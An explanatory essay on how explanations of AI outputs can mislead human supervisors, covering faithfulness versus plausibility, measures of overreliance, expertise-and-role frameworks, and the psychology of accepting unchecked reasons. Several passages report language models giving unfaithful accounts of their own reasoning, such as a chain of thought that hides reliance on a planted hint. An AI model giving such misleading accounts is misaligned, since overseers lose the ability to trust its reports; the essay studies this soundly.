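# When AI Explanations Mislead People: How the Supervisor's Expertise and the Explanation's Purpose Matter

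## What does it mean for an explanation to mislead someone?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of computer science that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people. An explanation might be a coloured image, a ranked list of factors or a paragraph of reasons, shown beside a model's answer or offered as an account of how the model works. Lawmakers have encouraged the field. Many readers interpret the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Both reflect the hope that a person who can see a model's reasons will catch its mistakes. But experiments have shown that explanations can also lead people to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected. How often this happens may depend on what the person knows and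 what the explanation is for, but studying either factor first requires a definition of "misleading".

Suppose a nurse in a walk-in clinic decides which patients to send for a diabetes test. A model classifies a 46-year-old man as "low risk" based on his record, with the explanation that his glucose is normal and his weight has not changed in two years. The nurse can accept the answer and send him home, or reject it and order the test. She is the supervisor, meaning the person who must judge a model or its output and can accept or reject it.

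The sentence she reads is a rationale, an explanation in ordinary language, now usually written by a language model. The clinic's software could have shown her something else. A heat map colours the parts of an image or text that most influenced the output, so the word "thirsty" in the man's notes might appear in dark red. A feature list ranks the measurements a model uses by importance, perhaps with glucose at the top and age further down. Some tools retrieve similar cases, such as three earlier patients with nearly the same record, and show their eventual diagnoses. A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the record that would have changed the answer. For example, the output would have been "high risk" if the glucose reading had been 135. If the nurse sees only the answer, with or without a confidence figure, she has bare advice.

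### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers on language-processing models often confused the two. They thought this was dangerous, and gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons, and wrongly believes that those reasons produced the prediction.

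People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to how a model works just by reading it, because they would already need to understand the model. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by intervening, for instance by deleting the words that a heat map marks as decisive and checking whether the output changes. Even these tests are unreliable with language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such a model may answer from what it learned in training instead of the text it is given, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

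A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would judge the answers better with these highlights, because highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the wrong answers. But the highlights would misrepresent what drove the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, since explanations simplify the process they describe, and they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is than whether it is faithful.

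### Three ways to be misled

**The explanation is false.** The sentence about glucose and weight may have had nothing to do with the output, which perhaps depended on the man's age instead. Well-documented cases come from language models that write out step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem whose prompt contained the hint "the answer is 4". The written steps looked like a real derivation, but analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing the intermediate value 0.8 because it led to 4.

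Planted hints are artificial, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges that most of this literature depends on them. It also points to unfaithful reasoning that occurs without hints, as when a model answers yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?". In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a more troubling example in GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. They gave it a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve and kill the men.

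To measure how often explanations mislead, Mayne and colleagues had five models predict how 18 others would answer slightly altered questions, first without the original explanation and then with it. The explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of the prediction errors, but in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This suggests that false explanations are a minority, though not a small one. However, the readers were models, and the questions all had two possible answers.

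A false explanation misleads the nurse about the model, though not necessarily about the patient, who may well be at low risk. The harm comes when she uses the explanation to predict what the model will do with the next patient, or to judge whether the model treats men and women alike.

**The explanation makes a wrong answer look right.** Now suppose that the man does have diabetes. The explanation is faithful, since the model did rely on his glucose and weight, but the answer is wrong, and the nurse, who had doubts, sends him home. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can produce a wrong answer together with a faithful account of how it got there. They borrow the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make incorrect answers appear correct. An explanation can have this effect whether or not it is faithful, as long as it is plausible and the answer is wrong.

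**The explanation is true, but the reader infers more from it than it contains.** Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, isolated this problem by using two kinds of model simple enough to guarantee faithful explanations. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed each person four kinds of explanation for predictions of disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to settle only one of them. For example, a feature list shows how much body-mass index matters to the model, but not whether a higher index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

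With the feature list, 68 percent of participants correctly judged the statement that the explanation settled. Far fewer noticed when an explanation left a statement open. Counterfactuals had the best result of the four forms, at 39 percent, and the feature list did significantly worse. The most readable explanations were among those that participants most often read too much into. Participants who read too much into the feature list were also more confident than those who saw its limits.

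People can act on this mistake. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, one participant saw that body weight ranked above exercise in a health prediction and concluded that she should change her diet instead of going to the gym. The ranking showed how much the model used each factor, not what would improve anyone's health.

People can misread even what an explanation states outright. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers sentences with heat maps and asked how important a given word had been to the model. The researchers had assigned the colours at random, so the workers only had to read the colour intensity. Their 7,500 ratings still varied with irrelevant features such as word length and sentence length. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word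 length.

People may make such errors because they tend to treat the model as a person with purposes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines models with two parts, one that selects words from a text and another that gives a verdict from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful explanation by the usual standard, because the verdict had no other input. Readers naturally take them as the evidence for the verdict. But the first part can reach a verdict itself and pass it to the second in code, for example by selecting commas for one outcome and full stops for the other. On film reviews, a separate program that received only the positions of the selected words recovered one such model's verdict 69 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the models use such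 a code, only that nothing in their design rules it out.

### Counting the misled

Wrong answers that look right are the easiest of these harms to count, because researchers can observe them in people's decisions. Trust is a person's belief or feeling that a model can be depended on, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is what the person does with the model's advice. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

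In an invented example, the nurse decides whether each of 100 patients needs the test. The model's advice is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. When she sees only the advice, she follows it in 60 of the 80 right cases and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. When she also sees a rationale, she follows the advice in 72 of the right cases and 14 of the wrong ones. Because the answer is either yes or no, she is correct whenever she rejects wrong advice. She therefore decides 60 + 12 = 72 cases correctly with the advice alone and 72 + 6 = 78 with the rationale.

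| | Bare advice | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 78 |
| False trust rate | 11.8% | 16.3% |
| Recovery rate | 60% | 30% |
| d-prime | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Accuracy has gone up, but the nurse now accepts 14 errors, compared with the 8 she would have accepted with no explanation. The rationale therefore led to a net increase of 6. A study that reports only how many wrong answers people accepted alongside an explanation has not shown that the explanation misled them.

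The false trust rate is the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct. For the nurse, it is 8 out of 68 with bare advice and 14 out of 86 with the rationale. The recovery rate is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person still ends with the right answer. For the nurse, it is 12 out of 20 with bare advice and 6 out of 20 with the rationale. When a question has more than two options, recovery requires finding the right answer as well as rejecting the model's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery on visual pattern puzzles. People who saw a rationale recovered from 16.2 percent of the model's errors, compared with 37.5 percent for people who saw the model's probabilities for each option. The gap is large, but with 20 people in each group it could be due to chance.

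Neither rate shows whether the nurse has become worse at telling good advice from bad or merely readier to say yes. For that, researchers borrow from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer separates a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating the oversight of AI in these terms, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the formulas to advice. Let H be the share of right advice that a person follows and F the share of wrong advice. Then

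d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: 50 percent becomes 0, and higher proportions become positive numbers. With bare advice the nurse's H is 75 percent and her F is 40 percent, which gives 0.674 − (−0.253), or about 0.93. With the rationale they are 90 and 70 percent, which gives 1.282 − 0.524, or about 0.76. A d-prime of zero would mean that she followed right and wrong advice equally often.

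Another measure, response bias, captures her general readiness to accept advice. It is minus half the sum of z(H) and z(F), and a negative value means she leans towards accepting. Hers moves from about −0.21 to −0.90. The rationale has made her much more willing to accept advice and somewhat worse at choosing which advice to accept. Her accuracy improves only because she is more willing to accept advice from a model that is right four times in five. She would have scored 80 if she had accepted every answer without reading it.

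Berger and colleagues compute H and F only from cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, because someone who would have given the same answer alone has not relied on the AI. Their values are therefore not comparable with the nurse's 0.93. The researchers reanalysed 16 experimental conditions with explanations, covering more than 50,000 decisions, and found no clear overall pattern of change in discrimination or bias.

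### When more accuracy is worth more errors

Whether an explanation raises average accuracy depends on how good the model is. Let g be the gain in people's accuracy when the model is right, l the loss when it is wrong, and p the model's own accuracy. The explanation then changes average accuracy by

p × g − (1 − p) × l

and this is zero when p = l / (g + l). Above that break-even accuracy the explanation helps on average, and below it the explanation hurts. In the clinic, g is 15 points (from 75 to 90 percent) and l is 30 points (recovery falls from 60 to 30 percent), so the break-even accuracy is 30/45, or 67 percent. At 80 percent the nurse gains 12 points and loses 6. If the model were right only 60 percent of the time, she would gain 9 and lose 12.

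The formula assumes that people would treat a worse model the same way, but they might not if they noticed its errors. It also counts all mistakes equally. With the rationale, the nurse makes 12 fewer wrong rejections but 6 more wrong acceptances, so if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice the harm of rejecting a right one, the rationale does more harm than good even at 80 percent.

Real results are rarely this clear. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with advice from a model that used more than one kind of data, found that rationales raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, a gain of 4.7 points and a loss of 2.3 give a break-even accuracy of 33 percent, which almost any model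 worth consulting would exceed. But the loss could plausibly be as large as about 8 points, which would raise the break-even accuracy to about 64 percent. The paper warns against treating the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

### Two numbers that are easy to misread

A false trust rate depends on both the person's behaviour and the model's error rate. With the rationale, the nurse follows 90 percent of right advice and 70 percent of wrong advice. If she does the same with a model that is right half the time, she accepts 45 right answers and 35 wrong ones of every 100 answers, and her false trust rate is 44 percent. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, her rate is about 4 percent. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) defined the measure in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Half of the model's answers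 in their experiment were wrong by design, and the false trust rates ranged from 41 to 47 percent. These are much higher than the nurse's 16.3 percent, but a person who accepted every answer would score 50 percent in their experiment and 20 percent in the clinic. The rate is therefore good for comparing groups that saw the same mix of right and wrong answers.

The false trust rate can still fall when a person accepts more wrong answers. If the rationale had led the nurse to follow 76 right answers and 10 wrong ones, her rate would have fallen from 11.8 to 11.6 percent, even though she would have accepted 10 wrong answers instead of 8.

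Trust ratings are even weaker evidence that anyone was misled. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain why in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, or distrust it and follow it anyway because she has to. Ratings can also change when decisions don't. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved pattern puzzles in three stages, first alone, then with the model's answer, then with an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 percent in the first stage, 49.8 percent in the second and 48.8 percent in the third. Their confidence in their own answers, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the model's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61), but rose to 3.81 when they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy had stopped improving.

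Accuracy can also differ without a measurable difference in trust. When the same researchers used questions from a law-school admission test, accuracy was 72.5 percent with the model's rationales, 55.5 percent with human experts' rationales and 47.0 percent with probabilities, but trust ratings did not differ reliably among the three groups. So if the nurse's trust rises from 3.5 to 4.5 after she starts reading rationales, she may be accepting more right answers, more wrong ones, or the same answers as before.

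## What can a supervisor know, and what can an explanation be for?

The nurse in the diabetes clinic knows a lot about illness and perhaps nothing about machine learning, and she reads the rationale to decide about one patient. An engineer who knows machine learning but little about illness might read the same rationale to find out why the model misses so many cases. Researchers have tried for years to describe such differences systematically. Most began by sorting people into groups and then working out what each group needed.

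### Sorting people by expertise or by role

Some schemes sort people by how much they know. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018) distinguishes AI novices, data experts (data scientists and specialists in fields such as medicine) and AI experts, who design the models. In this scheme, novices want to know roughly how a system works, whether to rely on it, whether it is biased and what it does with their data. Data experts want to inspect and tune a model, and AI experts want to understand its internals and debug it.

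Other schemes sort people by what they do. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) divides them into model builders, breakers and consumers. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles. For a medical tool, the software company is the creator, the doctor is the operator, the patient is the decision subject, earlier patients whose records trained the model are data subjects, and an official who inspects the tool is an examiner. The sixth role is the executor, who makes the decision. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed about who the executor was, because the doctor chooses the treatment and is responsible for it, but the patient has to agree.

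Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, objected that both kinds of scheme derive people's needs from the group they belong to. The label "creator" implies that someone both knows machine learning and wants to debug the model, yet an auditor with much less technical knowledge may want to examine the model in the same detail. The label "consumer" covers both doctors and patients. Scales from novice to expert mostly measure what people learn by study, so they miss what a patient knows from living with a disease. They also miss knowledge that carries over from one field to another. Suresh and colleagues cite a study of doctors who wanted a primer on AI but already knew from working with other clinical technology that a model's output would not be perfect.

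The objection is a little unfair to the papers it criticises. Tomsett and colleagues wrote that one person can fill several roles, and Mohseni and colleagues described their groups as an organisational convenience. But researchers still group people by role. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) include a table in which developers know little about the subject and a lot about the technology, doctors and bankers the reverse, auditors a medium amount about both, and patients and customers little about either. They acknowledge that a senior cardiologist and an overburdened junior doctor may use an explanation differently, but the table has one row for both.

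Some evidence suggests that what people need from an explanation depends more on its purpose than on their knowledge. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 specialists in explainable AI to rate, from one to five, how much 12 qualities of an explanation mattered for six purposes. They asked similar questions of 32 online workers with experience of investing, most of whom knew little about explainable AI. Both groups rated completeness as much more important for auditing a model (4.28 on average) than for supporting a decision (3.34). The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how their priorities shifted with the purpose. Among the specialists, the application (lending, hiring, investment, criminal justice or medicine) also made no detectable difference. However, the samples were small enough that the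 study could have missed a modest difference, and participants only imagined the tasks.

A survey in Romania, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, offers similar evidence. The groups it compared did not differ significantly in how much they valued clear explanations. But the median rating was 10 and the middle half of answers fell between 8 and 10, which left little room for a difference to appear.

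### Three types of knowledge in three contexts

Suresh and colleagues propose describing what a person knows separately from what she needs. They divide knowledge into three types. Formal knowledge consists of theories that people learn from textbooks over a long education. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory with tools, which people learn through demonstration and practice. Personal knowledge, which includes memories and values, comes from experience and is hard to write down.

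Each type can occur in three contexts: machine learning, the data domain (the field the model's data comes from) and the milieu, which is everything from the room where someone uses the model to the society around it. Suppose a tool classifies moles as harmless or suspicious from a photograph and a short medical record. The nine combinations might then look like this:

| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
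|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training a model | Building a model with a standard toolkit | A feel for which settings tend to work |
| Data domain | How skin cancer develops | Examining a mole and taking a biopsy | Remembering a harmless-looking mole that proved to be cancer |
| Milieu | Research on unequal access to health care | Familiarity with other AI products, such as virtual assistants | A patient's values and past experience of doctors |

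Two broader terms are enough to describe most experiments. AI expertise is knowledge of how machine-learning models and explanation methods work (the top row). Subject expertise is knowledge of the field the decision is about (the middle row). The finer division matters when someone has one type of knowledge without the others. For example, a patient with no medical training may know more than her doctor about how a mole has changed.

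### Goals, objectives and tasks

The other half of the framework describes needs at three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it, which people approach over many encounters. The middle level has seven shorter-term objectives, and the bottom level has five tasks that a person can carry out with an explanation. One task can serve several objectives. Suresh and colleagues reviewed 58 papers on the people who use explanations. The table gives the main links they describe and the number of papers in which they found each objective.

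| Objective | Tasks that can serve it | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Debug or improve a model | Detect mistaken or discriminatory behaviour; understand the model's strengths and limits | 21 |
| Ensure compliance with rules | Detect mistaken or discriminatory behaviour; understand how factors influence the output | 17 |
| Decide how to act on an output | Assess whether this prediction is reliable; understand the model's strengths and limits | 13 |
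| Justify an action that the output influenced | Understand what information the model uses | 21 |
| Understand how one's own data is used | Understand what information the model uses | 6 |
| Learn about a field | Understand how factors influence the output | 10 |
| Contest a decision | Assess whether this prediction is reliable; detect mistaken or discriminatory behaviour | 7 |

Separating tasks from objectives helps explain how a true explanation can mislead. The participant in *EUCA* who planned to change her diet had an explanation suited to the task of understanding how factors influence the output, but she used it to decide how to act.

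Building trust came up in 26 of the 58 papers, but assessing whether a given prediction is reliable came up in only 5. A supervisor needs to be able to make that assessment, because her trust can grow whether or not the model is reliable.

### One tool, four readers

In an invented case, the tool classifies a woman's mole as harmless, but it is an early cancer. Doctors had drawn ink rings around many of the suspicious moles in the training photographs, so the model learned to use ink as a sign of cancer, and the woman's mole has none. Such shortcuts also occur in real models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists pen annotations, skin markings and surgical staples among the irrelevant features that heat maps have highlighted.

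**The doctor** has formal and instrumental knowledge of skin disease but little AI expertise. She must decide whether to take a biopsy and justify her choice to the patient. The tool shows her a heat map with red along the edge of the mole. Doctors check the edge because an irregular outline is a warning sign, so she may conclude that the model examined the outline and found it regular. But the map shows only where something influenced the model's output, and in this case it was the absence of ink. The same problem arises with heart traces. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* points out that a highlighted segment doesn't prove that the algorithm relies on established knowledge of the heart.

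**The patient** knows that her mole has grown over the past two months. She needs to decide whether to accept the result or ask for a second opinion. She reads a rationale: "The mole is small and evenly coloured, like most harmless moles." Both observations are correct. She told the doctor about the growth, but nobody entered it in the record, so she may wrongly believe that the tool took the growth into account and that it made little difference to the result. A list of the information the model used would have helped her. If she were a retired skin specialist, she would still be the patient, but she might dismiss the rationale at once.

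**The developer** knows how to build and test models but has never worked in a clinic. To find the model's faults, he looks through heat maps for hundreds of test photographs. Many are red over purple lines around the moles. If he doesn't know that doctors mark skin with purple ink, he may take the lines for a symptom and conclude that the model has learned to recognise disease. The doctor would have seen the problem immediately. This is why Suresh and colleagues don't treat debugging as a need that only developers have.

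**The outside auditor** knows the relevant law and the research on unequal health care, and a moderate amount about medicine and machine learning. She needs to find out whether the tool works equally well for all patients. The company sends her a list of features, averaged over the test set, that doesn't include ethnicity. She may conclude that the model doesn't discriminate, but it could miss more cancers on dark skin without using ethnicity if the training photographs showed mostly light skin. She needs error rates for each group of patients, which a feature list doesn't contain.

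The doctor and the patient end up with false beliefs that bear directly on this mole, while the developer and the auditor are wrong about the model in general. Existing research covers the four very unevenly. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* reviewed studies of tools that analyse patients' speech and found that all of them produced explanations for AI researchers and developers. User studies in health care have concentrated on people like the doctor. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that decision support was the most common use of explanations in such studies, and that only one involved auditing a model.

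### The reader's purpose and the explainer's purpose

The framework covers the purposes of an explanation's reader, who may want to decide a case, find a model's faults, audit it for bias, contest a decision or learn about a subject. But the explainer, the person or organisation that chooses what to show the reader, has purposes too. Suresh and colleagues found persuasion in the papers they reviewed but left it out because it was imposed on the reader, for example by a company. That makes sense for a list of readers' needs, but it leaves out the explainer, who has the most to gain from misleading them.

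An explainer who wants to inform tries to give the reader an accurate picture, whether or not the reader then accepts the answer. An explainer who wants to justify an answer offers reasons to accept it. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define a justification as an account of why a decision is correct, which may have nothing to do with how the system reached it. The patient's rationale fits this definition because size and colour are reasonable grounds for thinking a mole harmless, even though the model relied on something else.

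An explainer who wants to persuade aims for acceptance itself, and may use whatever reasons achieve it. Rosenfeld and Richardson regard persuasion as a normal function of systems that recommend, train or tutor, whose explanations will probably have to steer the person towards an action. Mohseni and colleagues are warier, and describe research on how the wording and layout of explanations can deceive users for the benefit of others.

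One explainer can have several of these purposes. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of guiding principles. Its reasons for transparency include detecting errors and bias, fostering confidence, and encouraging the adoption of beneficial technologies. These aims are compatible when a device works well, but if it doesn't, telling doctors about its errors will reduce their confidence in it, which gives the manufacturer a reason to say less.

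A true explanation can also suit the explainer better than the reader. Suresh and colleagues discuss a mortgage applicant from a redlined neighbourhood, where lenders have historically refused to lend. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan if her income had been $3,000 higher. This helps if she wants to apply again, but if she wants to contest the decision, it draws her attention to her income and away from whether the model treats her neighbourhood unfairly. Tomsett and colleagues mention the bank's own worry that an applicant who understands the model well might be able to game it.

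People who read an explanation may also use it to explain a decision to others. The doctor reads the heat map to decide whether to do a biopsy, and may then show it to the patient to justify not doing one. If she has misread it, she passes her mistake on to the patient with a doctor's authority.

It is harder to say whose purpose a language model's rationale serves. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, argue that the models imitate human explanations in their training data, and people often explain to justify. When they asked a model for 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54, it answered 0.8117, though the correct figure is about 0.742. Asked to explain, it produced a calculation whose parts didn't add up to its total. No one had set out to persuade them of a wrong answer, but the explanation was still written to support one.

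### From describing people to predicting who will be misled

When Suresh and colleagues tested the framework on the 58 papers, every combination of knowledge and context, and every goal, objective and task, appeared in more than one paper. This is good evidence that the vocabulary covers the literature, but it doesn't show that people with one type of knowledge are harder to mislead than people with another, and the framework makes no such prediction. In the invented case, the doctor's subject expertise would have let her recognise the ink in the developer's heat maps, but it also led her to see a medical judgement in her own heat maps.

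Kunz and Kuhlmann expect a convincing rationale for a wrong answer to deceive lay people and inattentive users, and to mislead students, who can't yet judge what they are learning. They suggest that the same rationale might help a developer by exposing the model's faulty reasoning, and that a scientist looking for new ideas could judge it on its merits. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A test would need to compare readers with different AI or subject expertise, or give the same explanation to people with different purposes.

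Even the choice of participants for such experiments depends on what protects people from bad explanations. Suresh and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't recruit enough doctors could use medical students, who share doctors' formal knowledge. That works if doctors use formal knowledge to reject bad explanations. But if they rely on experience, such as remembering a harmless-looking mole that proved to be cancer, the students will do worse, and the experiment will make doctors look easier to mislead than they are.

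## Why do people accept explanations they have not checked?

The nurse in the diabetes clinic could check much of the rationale, including the normal glucose and steady weight it mentions, against the patient's record. She may accept it without looking because checking seems to take more effort than it saves. But psychologists have also described ways in which people accept an explanation without weighing it. They may be swayed simply because a reason is given, overrate how much they have understood, fill gaps with their own assumptions, or mistake good writing for good thinking. Expertise could fully protect someone from one of these tendencies but not at all from another. The evidence for some of them is much weaker than their fame suggests.

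### Reasons with nothing in them

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested whether people listen to reasons before they act on them. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or the reason "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier. Researchers call this last kind of reason a placebic explanation, after the placebo in medicine, because it has the form of a reason but contains no information.

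When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60 percent of people agreed to the plain request, 93 percent agreed when they heard the empty reason and 94 percent when they heard the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, 24 percent agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42 percent agreed when they heard the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a small favour when given any reason, and that they start to pay attention to the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

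The study is mostly known for the simpler claim that any reason works as well as a good one. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), objected that the data can't support even the more careful version. The 60 and 93 percent figures come from 15 people each, so the difference between them is five people. Across small and large favours, 37.5 percent of people agreed when given no reason and 50 percent when given an empty one, a gap of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11.

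Folkes ran three more studies at copying machines for *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In the first, people complied less often when they heard "because I don't want to wait" than when they heard "because I feel really sick", so they had evidently listened to the reason. The other two included requests from the 1978 study and did not reproduce its result. Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is surely true but much weaker than the claim in the business books.

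Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested this idea on software. Thirty people, all with a background in information technology, used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended salad for lunch, although the mother disliked it. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, including a statement that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The third read that the algorithm had worked out the calories from the mother's details, and saw how certain the system was.

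None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten in each of the other groups did. Eight of the ten who saw empty explanations felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with two who saw none and six who saw real ones. With only ten people in each group, the difference in salad choices could be due to chance. The empty explanations also had some content, since they included a promise of the best result, and people who chose the salad after reading them said they cared more about the result than about the mother's tastes. It's also debatable whether choosing the salad was a mistake, since the mother did want to lose weight.

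Larger experiments have found that people often fail to tell empty explanations from useful ones, but have not found that people prefer empty explanations to none. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should claim their state pensions. After each practice problem, participants saw the right answer with no explanation, an empty one or a useful one, such as that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Participants were equally satisfied with the software agent whether its explanations were empty or useful, and empty explanations did not make the practice session significantly more satisfying than no explanation did. On a later test without help, those who had read empty explanations missed the best age by 3.05 years on average, compared with 2.87 years for those who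 had read none and 2.52 for those who had read useful ones.

In a related experiment with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) also found no reliable difference in satisfaction among the three groups. Players who read empty explanations did well while the agent was recommending moves, but their average score fell by 21 percent once they were on their own, compared with 7 percent for players who had read no explanations. The researchers suspect that the empty explanations made people more confident in the agent, and that this made them more confident in themselves. Both experiments tested teaching, and the agent's answers were correct, so participants had no chance to accept a wrong one.

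Some bad explanations make people less inclined to trust an AI. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions. People who saw these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw none. Giving people a reason may therefore win their agreement when little is at stake and the text looks normal, but it doesn't do so reliably.

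### Overrating one's own understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write a step-by-step explanation of how each one worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. They had mistaken familiarity for understanding, and noticed the gaps only when they had to explain the devices themselves.

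A supervisor who feels that she understands a model has no obvious reason to look further. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues tested for an illusion of understanding, using explanations that show how much each feature raised or lowered a single prediction. According to Shymanski and colleagues, people who saw these explanations overrated their understanding, especially if they lacked knowledge of the field, and lowered their ratings after taking a test on the model. Xuan and colleagues add that the participants drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of individual cases.

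Suppose the nurse reads that the man's glucose lowered his risk score by 12 points and his age raised it by 3. After ten patients with similar explanations, she may feel that she knows how the model works. Then a colleague asks what the model would predict for a 70-year-old with the same glucose reading. She can't say, because nothing she has read shows whether age counts for more at 70 than at 46, or whether it counts for more when weight is rising. The question shows her that she understands the model less well than she thought, just as asking someone to explain how a zip works does.

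People can also overrate their knowledge of the subject, and so may ignore an explanation instead of accepting it. *Trust Me on This* (2026) describes an experiment on AI systems that search documents before they answer. Some participants dismissed or overlooked the explanations when they felt confident that they knew the topic, and participants' trust did not always match the quality of the answers. Someone who ignores explanations in this way may accept a wrong answer because it matches their own mistaken belief, even when the explanation would have revealed the error.

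### Filling in what the explanation leaves out

People can understand a true explanation and still answer a question it leaves open, as many did with the feature list in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. Xuan and colleagues found the same weakness in charts that show which combinations of measurements lead to each prediction, which are also easy to read.

Three of the same researchers later asked how people arrive at such conclusions. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: how much each feature had contributed, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. The researchers asked participants for some information that an explanation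 contained and some that it didn't.

Participants usually answered correctly when the explanation contained the information they needed. When it didn't, they often failed to notice and answered anyway by making an assumption about how the explanation worked. Some treated characteristics of a curve as evidence of how important the feature was. But a curve can rise steeply even when the feature contributes almost nothing to a particular applicant's score, because that applicant's value is typical. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky because, for simplicity, they hide technical details that readers need in order to tell what follows from the explanation and what doesn't.

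The paper also gives an example of a reader who sees that a feature lowered an applicant's score and wrongly concludes that the applicant should increase that feature. If the feature is the share of available credit already in use, the applicant might borrow more and get a lower score next time. Checking the explanation against the applicant's records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because everything in the explanation is true.

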